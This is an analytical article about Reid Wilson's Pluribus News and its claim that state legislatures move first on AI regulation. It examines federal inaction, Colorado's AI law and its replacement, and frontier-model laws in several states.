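# Reid Wilson and Pluribus News on states as the first movers in AI regulation

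## What is Pluribus News, and why does Reid Wilson expect policy to start in the states?

Pluribus News is an American digital news outlet that covers public policy in all 50 state legislatures. The journalist Reid Wilson founded it in 2022. He and his reporters treat the states as first movers, governments that legislate on a subject before others do, and he expects Congress to come later. They have covered artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, with state lawmakers writing rules while Congress stalls. Wilson was already using the idea to explain welfare, health insurance and criminal justice when the outlet launched, so he did not devise it for AI.

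The idea depends on federalism, the system in which one national government and 50 state governments make law for the same territory. Hannah McCarthy, in the *Starter Kit* from Civics 101, a podcast on American government, describes the relationship as "a constant swirl of conflict, negotiation and defiance". A bill typically becomes state law when both chambers of the legislature pass the same text and the governor signs it, although a governor can also let it take effect unsigned and legislators can override a veto. Congress can displace state law with federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption, because the Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. If a state acts before Congress, its law may therefore become the national model, or Congress may preempt it.

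### Wilson's career and the outlet's readers

Wilson comes from Seattle and studied at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. In *An Unblinking Focus on State News*, a 2023 podcast from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), he told the host, Tim Storey, that he had been a reporter since about 2005. He started as assistant to Chuck Todd at The Hotline, National Journal's political briefing, and eventually ran it. The Washington Post then hired him to run its first blog on state politics, and he also worked for The Hill, a newspaper about Congress. A speakers' bureau biography, Leading Authorities' *Reid Wilson* (2025), also lists work at the polling company Morning Consult. Wilson told Storey that he enjoyed being "the one guy covering 500 stories" in the states while 500 colleagues covered a single story at the Capitol.

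He also saw a gap in the market. In *Pluribus News Shines a Spotlight on All 50 Statehouses*, a December 2022 interview for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Peck describes a press briefing Wilson attended in Sacramento for the Post. Placards reserved seats for particular outlets, but not for the Post. A friend from the Los Angeles Times told him to sit anywhere, because 70 percent of those outlets had closed or no longer sent anyone. Wilson put the share at three quarters when he told Storey the story the next year. He raised seed money and began publishing on 3 October 2022 with four reporters, two editors including himself, and a pool of freelancers who knew particular capitals. The name comes from *E pluribus unum*, "out of many, one", the motto on the dollar bill.

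Wilson wanted readers who work in or around state government. He put the potential audience at roughly 12,000 legislative staff, 50,000 registered state lobbyists and 40,000 people in corporate and government affairs, plus the country's 7,386 state legislators. By these figures, lobbyists and corporate staff outnumber legislators and their aides by more than four to one. Wilson planned to fund Pluribus News through advertising, paid newsletter subscriptions and events, but he gave legislators and their staff all the reporting free, so the subscription income had to come from other readers. By the time of the NCSL interview, more than 1,500 legislators, about a fifth of the total, received the morning newsletter.

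Wilson is cautious about partisan argument because his readers are elected officials. He told Peck that they are people "with Rs and Ds after their names", and that arguing a liberal or conservative case would mean "shutting off half my audience". He also hoped he had a reputation for just wanting to tell the story, but the reason he spelled out is commercial, and it applies only to disputes between the parties. It doesn't discourage a bias towards statehouses over Congress, since legislators in both parties have reason to enjoy reading that their work comes first.

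Pluribus News' original subjects were politics, the economy, energy, health care, the environment, taxes and "disruption", by which Wilson meant matters such as cryptocurrency, cannabis and banking. AI was not on the list. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the date on Peck's interview. Austin Jenkins, who had covered the Washington State legislature for nearly two decades, took the disruption beat, according to the outlet's *About Us* page. He came to specialize in technology, so he often writes the outlet's AI stories instead of Wilson.

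### How a law travels, on Wilson's account

Political scientists call the spread of a law or an idea from one government to others "policy diffusion." Wilson's short version, which he repeats often enough to call it "my line," is that whatever happens in Sacramento, Albany or Austin today will happen in 25 states next year and federally the year after.

The sequence begins when a state acts because Congress has not. Wilson gave Storey the example of the Colorado River, whose shrinking supply western states were trying to manage while, in his view, Congress did nothing. He told Peck that most state legislatures also have to pass something every year because they operate under balanced-budget rules. This does not oblige them to regulate a new technology, but it does keep lawmakers negotiating.

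Legislators elsewhere then pick the idea up, and Wilson described several ways this happens. One is through conferences. At the 2022 NCSL meeting in Denver, legislators from West Virginia, New York and one of the Carolinas told him they wanted to catch up with California on electric school buses. Ideas spread faster through cable television. After Fox News took up transgender rights and critical race theory, he said, bills on those subjects appeared in 20 to 30 states within a week. Wilson wanted Pluribus News to spread ideas too, and told Storey he hoped a legislator somewhere would get the "next big idea" from reading it.

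States seldom copy each other's laws exactly. California passed a design code for online services that children use, and Wilson listed Minnesota, New York, Utah and Arkansas (and, he thought, Connecticut) as states where lawmakers had taken up their own versions. He said the differences were creating a "patchwork", the word critics use for state laws that differ so much that companies struggle to comply with all of them. He expected that Congress would eventually have to deal with it.

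In the 2022 interview, Wilson gave Peck three examples of policies that he believed had moved from the states to the federal government. Four Republican governors in the Midwest developed welfare reform, and Bill Clinton made it his signature domestic achievement. Mitt Romney's health law in Massachusetts became the foundation of Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act. Criminal justice reform began in states such as Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas as a joint project of the Koch brothers and George Soros, donors from opposite political camps. Wilson called it the one big bipartisan thing Donald Trump did in his first term.

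These precedents support the claim that important federal laws can start in the states, but they are weaker evidence for the timetable. Massachusetts enacted its health law in 2006, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Texas began its main prison reforms in 2007, eleven years before Trump signed the federal act in December 2018. The Massachusetts case also lacks the middle step, since no wave of 25 states adopted a similar requirement to buy insurance before Congress did. And Wilson picked all three examples because they reached a president's desk, so they cannot show how often state policies get that far. Estimating that would also require counting the ideas that stayed in one state or stopped at ten.

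A law's spread also doesn't show that it is good. "Good public policy transmits like a virus, and so does bad policy," Wilson told Peck. The laws that spread most may be the ones that the regulated companies prefer. In July 2026, Pluribus News reported that that year's state data privacy laws mostly followed an industry-backed template that Virginia had adopted first, in 2021. Few states had copied Maryland's 2024 law, which set broader limits on the data that companies may collect. The case fits Wilson's idea that states copy one another, but it suggests that they do so over many years.

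### The theory as a forecast

In his slogan, Wilson predicts that about 25 more states will take up a first mover's idea within a year, and that Congress will then follow. Anyone can check these claims against the record, but they first have to make two decisions that Wilson leaves open.

The first concerns what it means for something to "happen" in a state. His Fox News example counts introduced bills, which is an easy standard to meet. State Affairs (2026), the policy-information company that now owns Pluribus, reports that more than 135,500 bills were introduced in state legislatures in 2025. With that many bills, a popular idea would probably turn up in 25 states. Enactment is much harder, and some legislatures cannot keep to a one-year schedule. Texas, whose capital is named in the slogan, holds a regular session only every other year.

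The federal half of the prediction is just as vague. According to the outlet's own page, an idea will "come to" Congress the year after the states take it up, and a single hearing or a doomed bill would satisfy that. Wilson made a stronger prediction, with a longer timeline, when he spoke to Midwestern legislators in July 2023. He said that events in Des Moines or Madison would happen in 25 other states the next year and then "become federal policy in a few years". A bill in committee would not satisfy that version. His older examples fit it better, though eleven years is more than most people would call "a few". Under either version, it is unclear whether Congress follows a state when it preempts the state's law and replaces it with something weaker or with nothing. Congress built on state work in all three of Wilson's cases, so a reader who has only those in mind could easily miss this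 possibility.

The Midwestern speech brought AI under the theory. CSG Midwest's *Reid Wilson* (2023), an account of the speech from the regional office of the Council of State Governments, lists many subjects on which he saw states innovating, often with support from both parties. They included crisis lines and school counselors, rebates for electric vehicles, road repairs, broadband grants, election security, and laws on the effects of social media and AI. Wilson offered no separate forecast for AI. A few weeks later he interviewed about 35 legislators at the NCSL summit in Indianapolis and was struck by how many were trying to work out what AI was and what government should do about it. "Everybody is going to have a different answer," he told Storey. That is a more cautious expectation than 25 copies in a year, and both can be tested against the state AI laws passed since then.

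Wilson was also less sure than his slogan suggests that statehouses would stay more productive than Washington. He told Peck's readers how refreshing he found legislators who simply wanted to talk about a good idea. But in the Midwest he warned that "that which infects D.C. is creeping into the states", and blamed constant campaigning, partisan news channels and the decline of statehouse reporting. If he is right, states will become a less dependable first step in his sequence.

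### Ownership and commercial interest

Wilson no longer owns the outlet on his own. The "About Us" page still names CPR Media Inc., "solely owned by Reid Wilson", as the owner, but that text dates from the launch period. State Affairs has since announced, in an undated notice, that Pluribus News is now part of the company. This happened by 18 September 2025, because that day's copy of State Affairs' *50 States* lists Pluribus as one of the company's titles, with Kyle Trygstad as managing editor and Wilson as "GM, Enterprise News" (GM stands for general manager). Wilson held the same title in June 2026, according to the leadership list in State Affairs' *Build the Future of State Government*. The Leading Authorities biography, which calls Pluribus the nation's only independent outlet of its kind, is therefore also out of date.

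Pluribus's new parent, State Affairs, is a larger and different sort of business. It has bought older statehouse titles, including the Indiana newsletter covered in IBJ's *Howey Politics sold to digital news startup State Affairs*, and it combines their reporting with software that tracks bills and regulations. In July 2026 it announced $70 million in total funding, from investors including Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures, and named Walmart, Mastercard and McDonald's as customers. It also sells advertising aimed at lawmakers. On its sales page *inform the influential*, which lists Pluribus among the publications on offer, State Affairs promises advertisers an audience of more than 250,000, including over 7,000 legislators. Another sales page, *Advocacy Starts With Policy Intelligence*, describes a technology association that ran a campaign on privacy and AI governance bills across more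 than 20 state debates.

All of this gives Pluribus a stake in the importance of statehouses. The 25-states line appears in its mission statement and in a recruitment notice, where it follows the words "Washington is broken", so Pluribus also uses the theory to sell itself. If most big policies begin in state capitals, a lobbyist in Washington has a good reason to subscribe. The incentives are mixed, however, because State Affairs also sells federal tracking, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, one of the companies that state AI laws regulate. More state bills give Pluribus more to report and advertisers more reason to buy ads, whichever side wins.

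This kind of interest is a reason to check Wilson's claims, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. People with other business models say similar things. Chris Fitzsimon, who runs the nonprofit network States Newsroom, told Nieman Lab's *Pew’s Stateline finds a new home with nonprofit States Newsroom* (2023) that state government affects people's lives the most and gets the least coverage, though he too has a statehouse newsroom to fund. Lobbying spending is better evidence, because lobbyists are risking their clients' money. Wilson told Storey that interest groups had spent about $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in a year and $2.2 billion in the 27 states with comparable disclosure rules. If the other 23 states attract as much on average, which they may not, the total for all 50 would be about $4.1 billion. Either way, companies plainly believe that state legislatures can help or hurt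 them. Their spending doesn't show whether Congress will follow, since much of it goes to stopping bills before they spread.

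## How did Pluribus News report federal inaction on AI, and was it right?

*Absent federal action, states consider AI laws*, published by Pluribus News in the first week of October 2023, is a good early example of how Wilson's outlet covered Washington and AI. It reported on a panel that the outlet itself had organized, held the day after the House of Representatives removed its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. Four state legislators spoke. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, and the Democrats James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado had each sponsored their state's data privacy law. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat and a lawyer who had worked in the tech industry, had led the creation of a technology caucus in her legislature.

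Only Capriglione predicted what Washington would do, saying he had "zero faith in the federal government actually doing anything" on AI before the Texas legislature met in 2025 or 2027. Texas was "way ahead", he joked, because it had a Speaker. Maroney said it was "incumbent upon the states to lead in the absence of federal legislation", and he expected his own work on AI to take several years. Maldonado said technology moves at the speed of light and everything else at the speed of molasses, a complaint that applies to Richmond as well as Washington. She wanted to start with fields such as health care and criminal justice, where automated decisions affect people's lives most directly. Rodriguez worried about AI in employment decisions, but he was tired after passing the privacy law and warned against trying to do everything at once.

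Pluribus News turned these remarks into a broader claim. In the opening paragraph, it attributed to state lawmakers the assumption that Congress would "drag its feet", which is a fair summary of Capriglione and perhaps of Maroney. In the next paragraph, it presented inaction by the whole federal government as fact, describing in its own voice a "new normal" in which state legislators were "stepping into regulatory voids left by the federal government". The article quotes no member of Congress or federal official who might have disputed this. The outlet used narrower wording in *Q&A*, its interview with Maroney later that fall, where it wrote that lawmakers were acting "on the assumption that Congress will not act first".

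### The lesson from data privacy

The panelists argued against waiting. Maroney said that data privacy had taught legislators to start earlier. "We waited on the privacy stuff", Capriglione said, and in the meantime companies collected "hundreds of thousands of data points on every single citizen". A later law can restrict how companies use such data, but it cannot easily undo the collection. Rodriguez told industry and consumer groups that "at the end of the day we can always fix it". If delay does permanent harm and a bad law is easy to repair, legislators should act early. The second condition is doubtful, because a repair needs a new majority and a governor's signature. How easily a law can be repaired became a practical question in Colorado after Rodriguez's own AI bill passed in 2024.

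Congress and the Texas legislature had both kept people waiting for a privacy law. Congress had debated a national one for years, and in 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill that never reached a floor vote. California enacted its privacy law in 2018, and the Texas legislature, which Capriglione's "we" included, could have copied it well before 2023.

The privacy precedent, which gave the panelists their best argument for moving first, is also awkward for Wilson's theory. In *Technology Federalism*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Kohler (2025) counted at least nineteen states with comprehensive privacy laws since 2018. After about seven years, the states were still short of the 25 that Wilson's slogan predicts in one year, and Congress had not followed with a law of its own.

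The privacy laws did give the states a head start on AI, since some states were regulating it before they had any law with AI in its title. Kohler found that most of these privacy laws regulate automated decision-making or profiling. They often require companies to disclose such systems, assess their effects and let people opt out when the decision concerns matters such as loans, jobs or housing.

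### Wilson's own account in 2025

Chuck Todd (2025) interviewed Wilson, his former assistant at The Hotline, on his podcast episode *Zohran Mamdani's Win Is A Political Earthquake*, while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws. Wilson said that the states had "really taken a lead" on AI and that the cause was bipartisan. He pointed to the multistate working group around Maroney and Capriglione, but said the two men were taking "very different approaches". That is evidence of shared interest, but not of agreement on a bill.

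Wilson also said that a very liberal Democrat from Maryland and a very conservative Republican from Utah can talk pleasantly about policy at national conferences because they will never run against each other. This explains cooperation between states better than it explains votes within a state, and Wilson conceded that the parties in Wisconsin barely speak. Better evidence of cooperation between the parties came a year later, when Illinois legislators passed a bill on the largest AI models almost unanimously.

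Todd asked which rules had been easiest to pass. Wilson named limits on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated decisions about, for example, jobs, housing or medical care. He called these limits the "low hanging fruit" and said a lot of states were passing rules barring AI from turning someone down without human oversight.

Wilson's claim was too optimistic. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, a June 2026 story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reported that state lawmakers had stepped back from their broader bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. Colorado had passed the first dedicated law in 2024, but it had not taken effect when Wilson spoke. His claim is more accurate for the automated-decision clauses in the privacy laws, which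 did spread.

Todd doubted that states could enforce any of this, because people who understand code as well as the programmers who wrote it don't work for government salaries. Wilson replied that states didn't need such experts. A housing agency could oversee housing decisions, and an insurance or medical examiner could tell whether a company had refused a procedure for a bad reason. State attorneys general could enforce the rules too. His answer is convincing for a single refusal, but discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. To tell whether software rejects one group of tenants more often than another, an agency needs records of those decisions and someone who can analyze them.

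Wilson's answer also weakens the claim of a federal void. If ordinary agencies can police AI with ordinary expertise, federal agencies can too. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, much of the federal effort consisted of agencies applying their existing powers, considering whether they needed more, and obtaining voluntary commitments from industry. State legislators can go further than agencies by creating new duties, such as human review, for agencies to enforce.

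### What Congress did

The panelists' pessimism about Congress was largely justified. The Congressional Research Service found that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, supported research and set up an office and committees to coordinate federal work on AI. Others required agencies to list their uses of AI or train their staff. None created broad powers to regulate private AI companies.

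Congress was still active on AI. The Senate held nine "AI Insight Forums" in 2023 and published a policy roadmap in May 2024, and a House task force issued 89 recommendations that December. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, for doing much of this work in private, which they call a consequential mistake. It is hard to know whether open hearings would have produced a law.

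The best counterexample is the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, while Capriglione's legislature was in session. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does little to restrict how companies build image generators, so it is far from a comprehensive AI law, but it is a binding federal rule on one harmful use of AI. It also fits Wilson's theory that states act first and Congress follows. New Jersey had a law against such images in 2004, about two decades before Congress acted. Virginia extended its own law to computer-made fakes in 2019, and nearly every state had some version before the federal law passed.

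The wider debate in 2026 produced nothing comparable. In March the White House published a legislative framework and, according to the law firm Proskauer, asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year. A bipartisan House draft followed in June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but leaders of both parties showed little enthusiasm for it. Boudreaux's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber by August. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills, and News From The States'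 *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

The Democrats then won both chambers. On 19 November the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* that Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, answered with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. Both men were describing work for the Congress that meets in January 2027. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and the later of Capriglione's two dates was weeks away.

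### Inaction by whom?

However, Capriglione had referred to "the federal government" as a whole, and his claim was wrong within a month. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. It also required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and testing. The following spring, Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* described a hearing at which lawmakers and witnesses agreed that Congress had failed to regulate AI. According to the article, this failure had spurred both the executive branch and the states to act, which is more accurate than saying that states alone filled a void.

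Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six days after the Texas legislature convened, ending its reporting requirements. A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, but repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers. Pluribus News was therefore right to focus on legislation, though it was wrong to treat the lack of legislation as a lack of any federal policy.

"Inaction" describes the executive branch even less well under Trump, because the light touch is deliberate. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance promised a plan that avoided "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he and a group of AI company leaders signed an agreement in September 2026 on internal and external reviews of the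 technology. Critics can fairly call this inadequate, but the administration chose voluntary promises over binding rules. That choice may also constrain the new Congress. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that any AI bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

"Stalled" describes Congress better than "inactive". Some members wanted to leave the industry alone, and the House task force recommended an incremental approach. But by 2026 the president, many Democrats and some Republicans were all asking for a federal law, and they could not agree on its contents.

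### How other outlets told the story

Many others described the states' role similarly. The Associated Press story on ABC News referred to an "AI regulatory vacuum left by the federal government", which is very close to what Pluribus News had written in 2023. In September 2026, States Newsroom's site News From The States ran an episode titled *States take the lead on regulating AI as federal action lags*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, has also called the states the leader in regulating AI. The Congressional Research Service, which does not write for a statehouse audience, wrote that states were enacting their own laws "in the absence of federal AI regulations".

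Kohler was more careful than the journalists. He called the states "regulators of first resort" and repeated the old description of them as laboratories of democracy, but he also credited the federal government with a "swift and energetic response" to generative AI. He described the state response as parallel to the federal one, "equally active but less coordinated". He published in February 2025, weeks after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and warned that federal policy might change dramatically.

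Wilson's description of federal inaction is widely shared. He also predicts that Congress will eventually take up what the states have started, but its inaction is weak support for that. If state laws fill the gap well enough, members of Congress have less reason to legislate, unless companies that dislike those laws press them to.

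## Have state AI laws worked as laboratories, as the outlet describes them?

Wilson expects other states, and eventually Congress, to take up what a first mover has tried. The usual metaphor for this comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the 1932 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's rule requiring a license to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new social and economic policies without risk to the other states. Later writers turned this into "laboratories of democracy".

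Brandeis used the laboratory metaphor to ask judges to leave a state alone, and politicians now use it to ask the same of Congress. In June 2025 eight Republican state lawmakers held an online press conference against the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* quotes Utah Senator Heidi Balderree as saying the founders had created the states as "learning laboratories of the nation", though the metaphor dates from about 145 years after the founders. Dan Knodl of Wisconsin said Congress shouldn't "put handcuffs on the laboratories", since the states could do much of its hard work.

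That autumn Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont, made the same argument. She told Pluribus News that the federal level was gridlocked and that states could be "the laboratories of democracy and work much faster". She and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, were co-chairing a new 12-member task force on state AI policy set up by Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger lawmakers.

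By January 2026 the outlet was presenting the laboratory metaphor as fact. Jenkins (2026), in *6 tech policy trends to watch in ‘26*, wrote that states had become "laboratories for regulating artificial intelligence", social media and data privacy. The lawmakers had used the metaphor to defend their own power to legislate, and it helps them because it makes a law sound provisional and harmless to neighboring states. When Jenkins wrote, the best-known state experiment, in Colorado, had not begun.

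### Colorado's experiment

It started as a 37-page Connecticut bill that Maroney introduced in February 2024 after months of consultation. He wanted to write a national template for AI like the one that had emerged for data privacy. The Connecticut Senate passed a slimmed-down version on a party-line vote. The House never voted on it, because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, threatened a veto and said the bill could stifle innovation.

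One day after the bill died, Colorado's legislature passed a similar one at the end of its session. According to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, Rodriguez had borrowed heavily from Maroney, whom he knew from their work on privacy. Maroney said Connecticut had "given up its opportunity to lead".

The Colorado law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, education or health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law also required risk management and impact assessments. People had a right to know when AI was involved and to appeal a decision that went against them.

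No company ever had to comply with the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A year later they had not changed it, and Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and other Democrats asked them to delay it until January 2027. They delayed it to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI bias law. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), the company argued that the law violated the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups,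 such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

Weiser agreed to a pause the same day. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung called this the first win for the department's task force against state AI laws. It was a win in practice, but Colorado had consented to the pause and the judge had not decided whether the law was constitutional.

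The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Rodriguez sponsored that bill too, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. A company must still give notice when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

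Rodriguez told the 2023 panel that legislators could always fix a law. Colorado's legislators did fix theirs, but they took two years and removed the duty that had made the state a first mover.

By 20 November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) had called the original law "never implemented". Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later, because the April order also protects companies from penalties under any law that replaces the first. Under the terms Proskauer quotes, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file its motion, and the state must wait to enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

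### Did other states copy it?

Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, from October 2024, correctly predicted that the next year would bring bills modeled on Colorado's AI law. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, gives the best count, tracking 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' work on AI. No state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. In Connecticut, the Senate again approved a pared-back version of Maroney's bill, which again did not become law.

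By Wilson's slogan, Colorado's approach should have spread to 25 states within a year. No other state enacted a law like Colorado's. Introduced bills are an easier test, but only about 11 percent of the 210, or roughly two dozen, dealt with high-risk AI or automated decisions. Even if every one had imitated Colorado and come from a different state, the total would only just have approached 25.

Parts of Colorado's law did spread to other states. Gluck and her coauthors found its focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in 2025 laws from Utah and Montana, and a similar structure in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas laws on government use of AI. Republicans control all five legislatures, so the law's terms spread across party lines more easily than its duties did. Shared definitions make later laws easier to compare and comply with, but they don't by themselves protect anyone from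 a biased hiring tool.

Connecticut finally passed its own AI law in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that it covers automated hiring tools, companion chatbots, AI-generated content and frontier models, with duties starting in stages. Since 1 October, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated system made the decision. Connecticut, which supplied the text for Colorado's law, therefore had a rule on automated discrimination in force before Colorado did.

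Legislators elsewhere learned from Colorado which bills survive. Broad frameworks drew strong opposition from industry and free-market groups, and Gluck and colleagues describe lawmakers turning to narrower bills that mostly required disclosure. But nobody could learn whether a duty of care reduces discrimination, or what it costs, because no company had operated under one.

### Frontier models

The second set of trials took place in California and New York, which both passed laws on frontier models in 2025. Legislators single out these models because of the risk of catastrophe, such as a large-scale security failure or an attack on critical infrastructure. The bills applied to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and meet a financial test. Developers had to write down how they would control the most serious risks, and California also required public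 transparency reports and whistleblower protections.

California had already learned from a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose recommendations included whistleblower protections and outside evaluations. The 2025 bills in both states left out two of the vetoed bill's requirements, independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. This is closer to revising a design after criticism than to running an experiment, but the revised version became law.

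In February 2026, Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported that bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah built on the two laws, responding to fears that AI would cause catastrophes and fears that it would hurt children. The combination makes political sense because a legislator who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched may still want to vote for child safety.

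Of the four, only Illinois is known to have enacted a frontier-model law that year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it went further than the laws it was modeled on. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois thus adopted an idea that California's governor had vetoed two years earlier.

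The White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill, and they did not pass it before the session ended. Pressure from a Republican administration on a Republican legislature worked without a federal statute to displace state law. The Nebraska and Tennessee bills do not appear to have become law either.

More than a year after California acted, four states have laws covering frontier models, counting California itself and Connecticut, whose 2026 act includes some provisions on them. Wilson's forecast fails here too, although two states followed California and New York within a year, which is a better record than Colorado's.

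The number of copies may be a poor measure of influence here. Only a few companies build frontier models, and nearly all of the American ones do business in California. When one of them publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, people in Tennessee can read it too. One state can thus change the conduct of a whole industry without any other legislature acting.

That reach fits poorly with the laboratory metaphor, because Brandeis imagined a trial that posed no risk to the rest of the country. In *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, Golden and Levinson, two law professors at the University of Texas, object that states are "commonly not well isolated from one another". Tennessee would share the benefit if California's rules made models safer and the harm if they slowed development, though Tennesseans had no vote on those rules. There is also no unaffected state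 to compare with California.

### Who designs the experiments?

Ideas about AI spread largely through the multistate working group. Maroney told Pluribus News about his plans for it in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. By October 2024 it had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. Members met every two months, sometimes with outside experts and sometimes in closed sessions. Maroney said the tech industry had told them "loud and clear" that it disliked a patchwork of laws, so the group tried to agree on concepts and definitions early while leaving each state free to write its own bill. The parts of Colorado's law that spread were also definitions, which suggests that the group had some effect, though legislators could have copied them straight from the statute.

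Legal scholars have a more basic objection to the idea that states are experimenters. State legislators have small staffs, short sessions and little expertise, and a state can save effort by waiting to copy another state. National interest groups make up for this by supplying research, talking points and draft bills, and they push the same proposal wherever they have allies. On this view, the groups use the states to run their own experiments. Golden and Levinson agree that state governments are often neither the main force behind such experiments nor the best equipped to conduct them.

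The AI bills offer some support for this. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network that circulates model bills, publishes a "Right to Compute Act", and in 2025 Montana enacted a right to compute that limits the state's power to restrict AI. Four legislatures also considered the same unusual mixture of catastrophe and child safety in one winter, which suggests a common source. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a national nonprofit based in Washington, hosted the June 2025 press conference and coordinated a letter from 260 state legislators against the moratorium.

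The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which gets over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector, convened the working group's meetings. Critics of state AI laws accused the Forum of trying to import European-style regulation. In February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this and announced that it would stop supporting the group. He wrote that the Forum had been a neutral facilitator and that "lawmakers drive the agenda and discussion." A steering committee chaired by Maroney and made up mostly of state legislators from both parties chose the topics.

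Polonetsky was defending his own organization, but the Colorado case supports him. Maroney developed a bill and Rodriguez, a colleague he had met through earlier legislation, adapted it, so legislators were learning from each other much as Wilson describes. Polonetsky's Texas example is weaker. To show that the Forum had not written Capriglione's AI bill, he pointed out that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. That clears the Forum but confirms that an outside group helped draft the bill. The reply also answers only part of the objection, because it addresses supplying the text of a bill but not the smaller power of choosing a meeting's agenda.

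I think legislators clearly carried the Colorado idea, while the 2026 frontier bills look more like a coordinated campaign.

### Has anyone measured the results?

State AI bills vary widely. Gluck and colleagues sorted those from 2025 into at least eighteen types. Fiefia told Pluribus News that Utah preferred to regulate the companies that deploy AI, while Priestley often wanted to regulate developers, partly to leave room for smaller innovators. A legislature choosing between those approaches would want to know which had worked better.

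There is little evidence of whether state AI laws have worked. Gluck and colleagues report what states introduced and enacted, and about 9 percent of the bills they tracked became law. Those figures don't show whether fewer people unfairly lost a job or a loan. Colorado's original law can never provide that evidence. Its replacement will provide less than the original would have, because the legislature dropped the impact assessments, which would have required companies to examine their own systems for bias. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, but a record that a notice was sent doesn't show whether the decision was fair.

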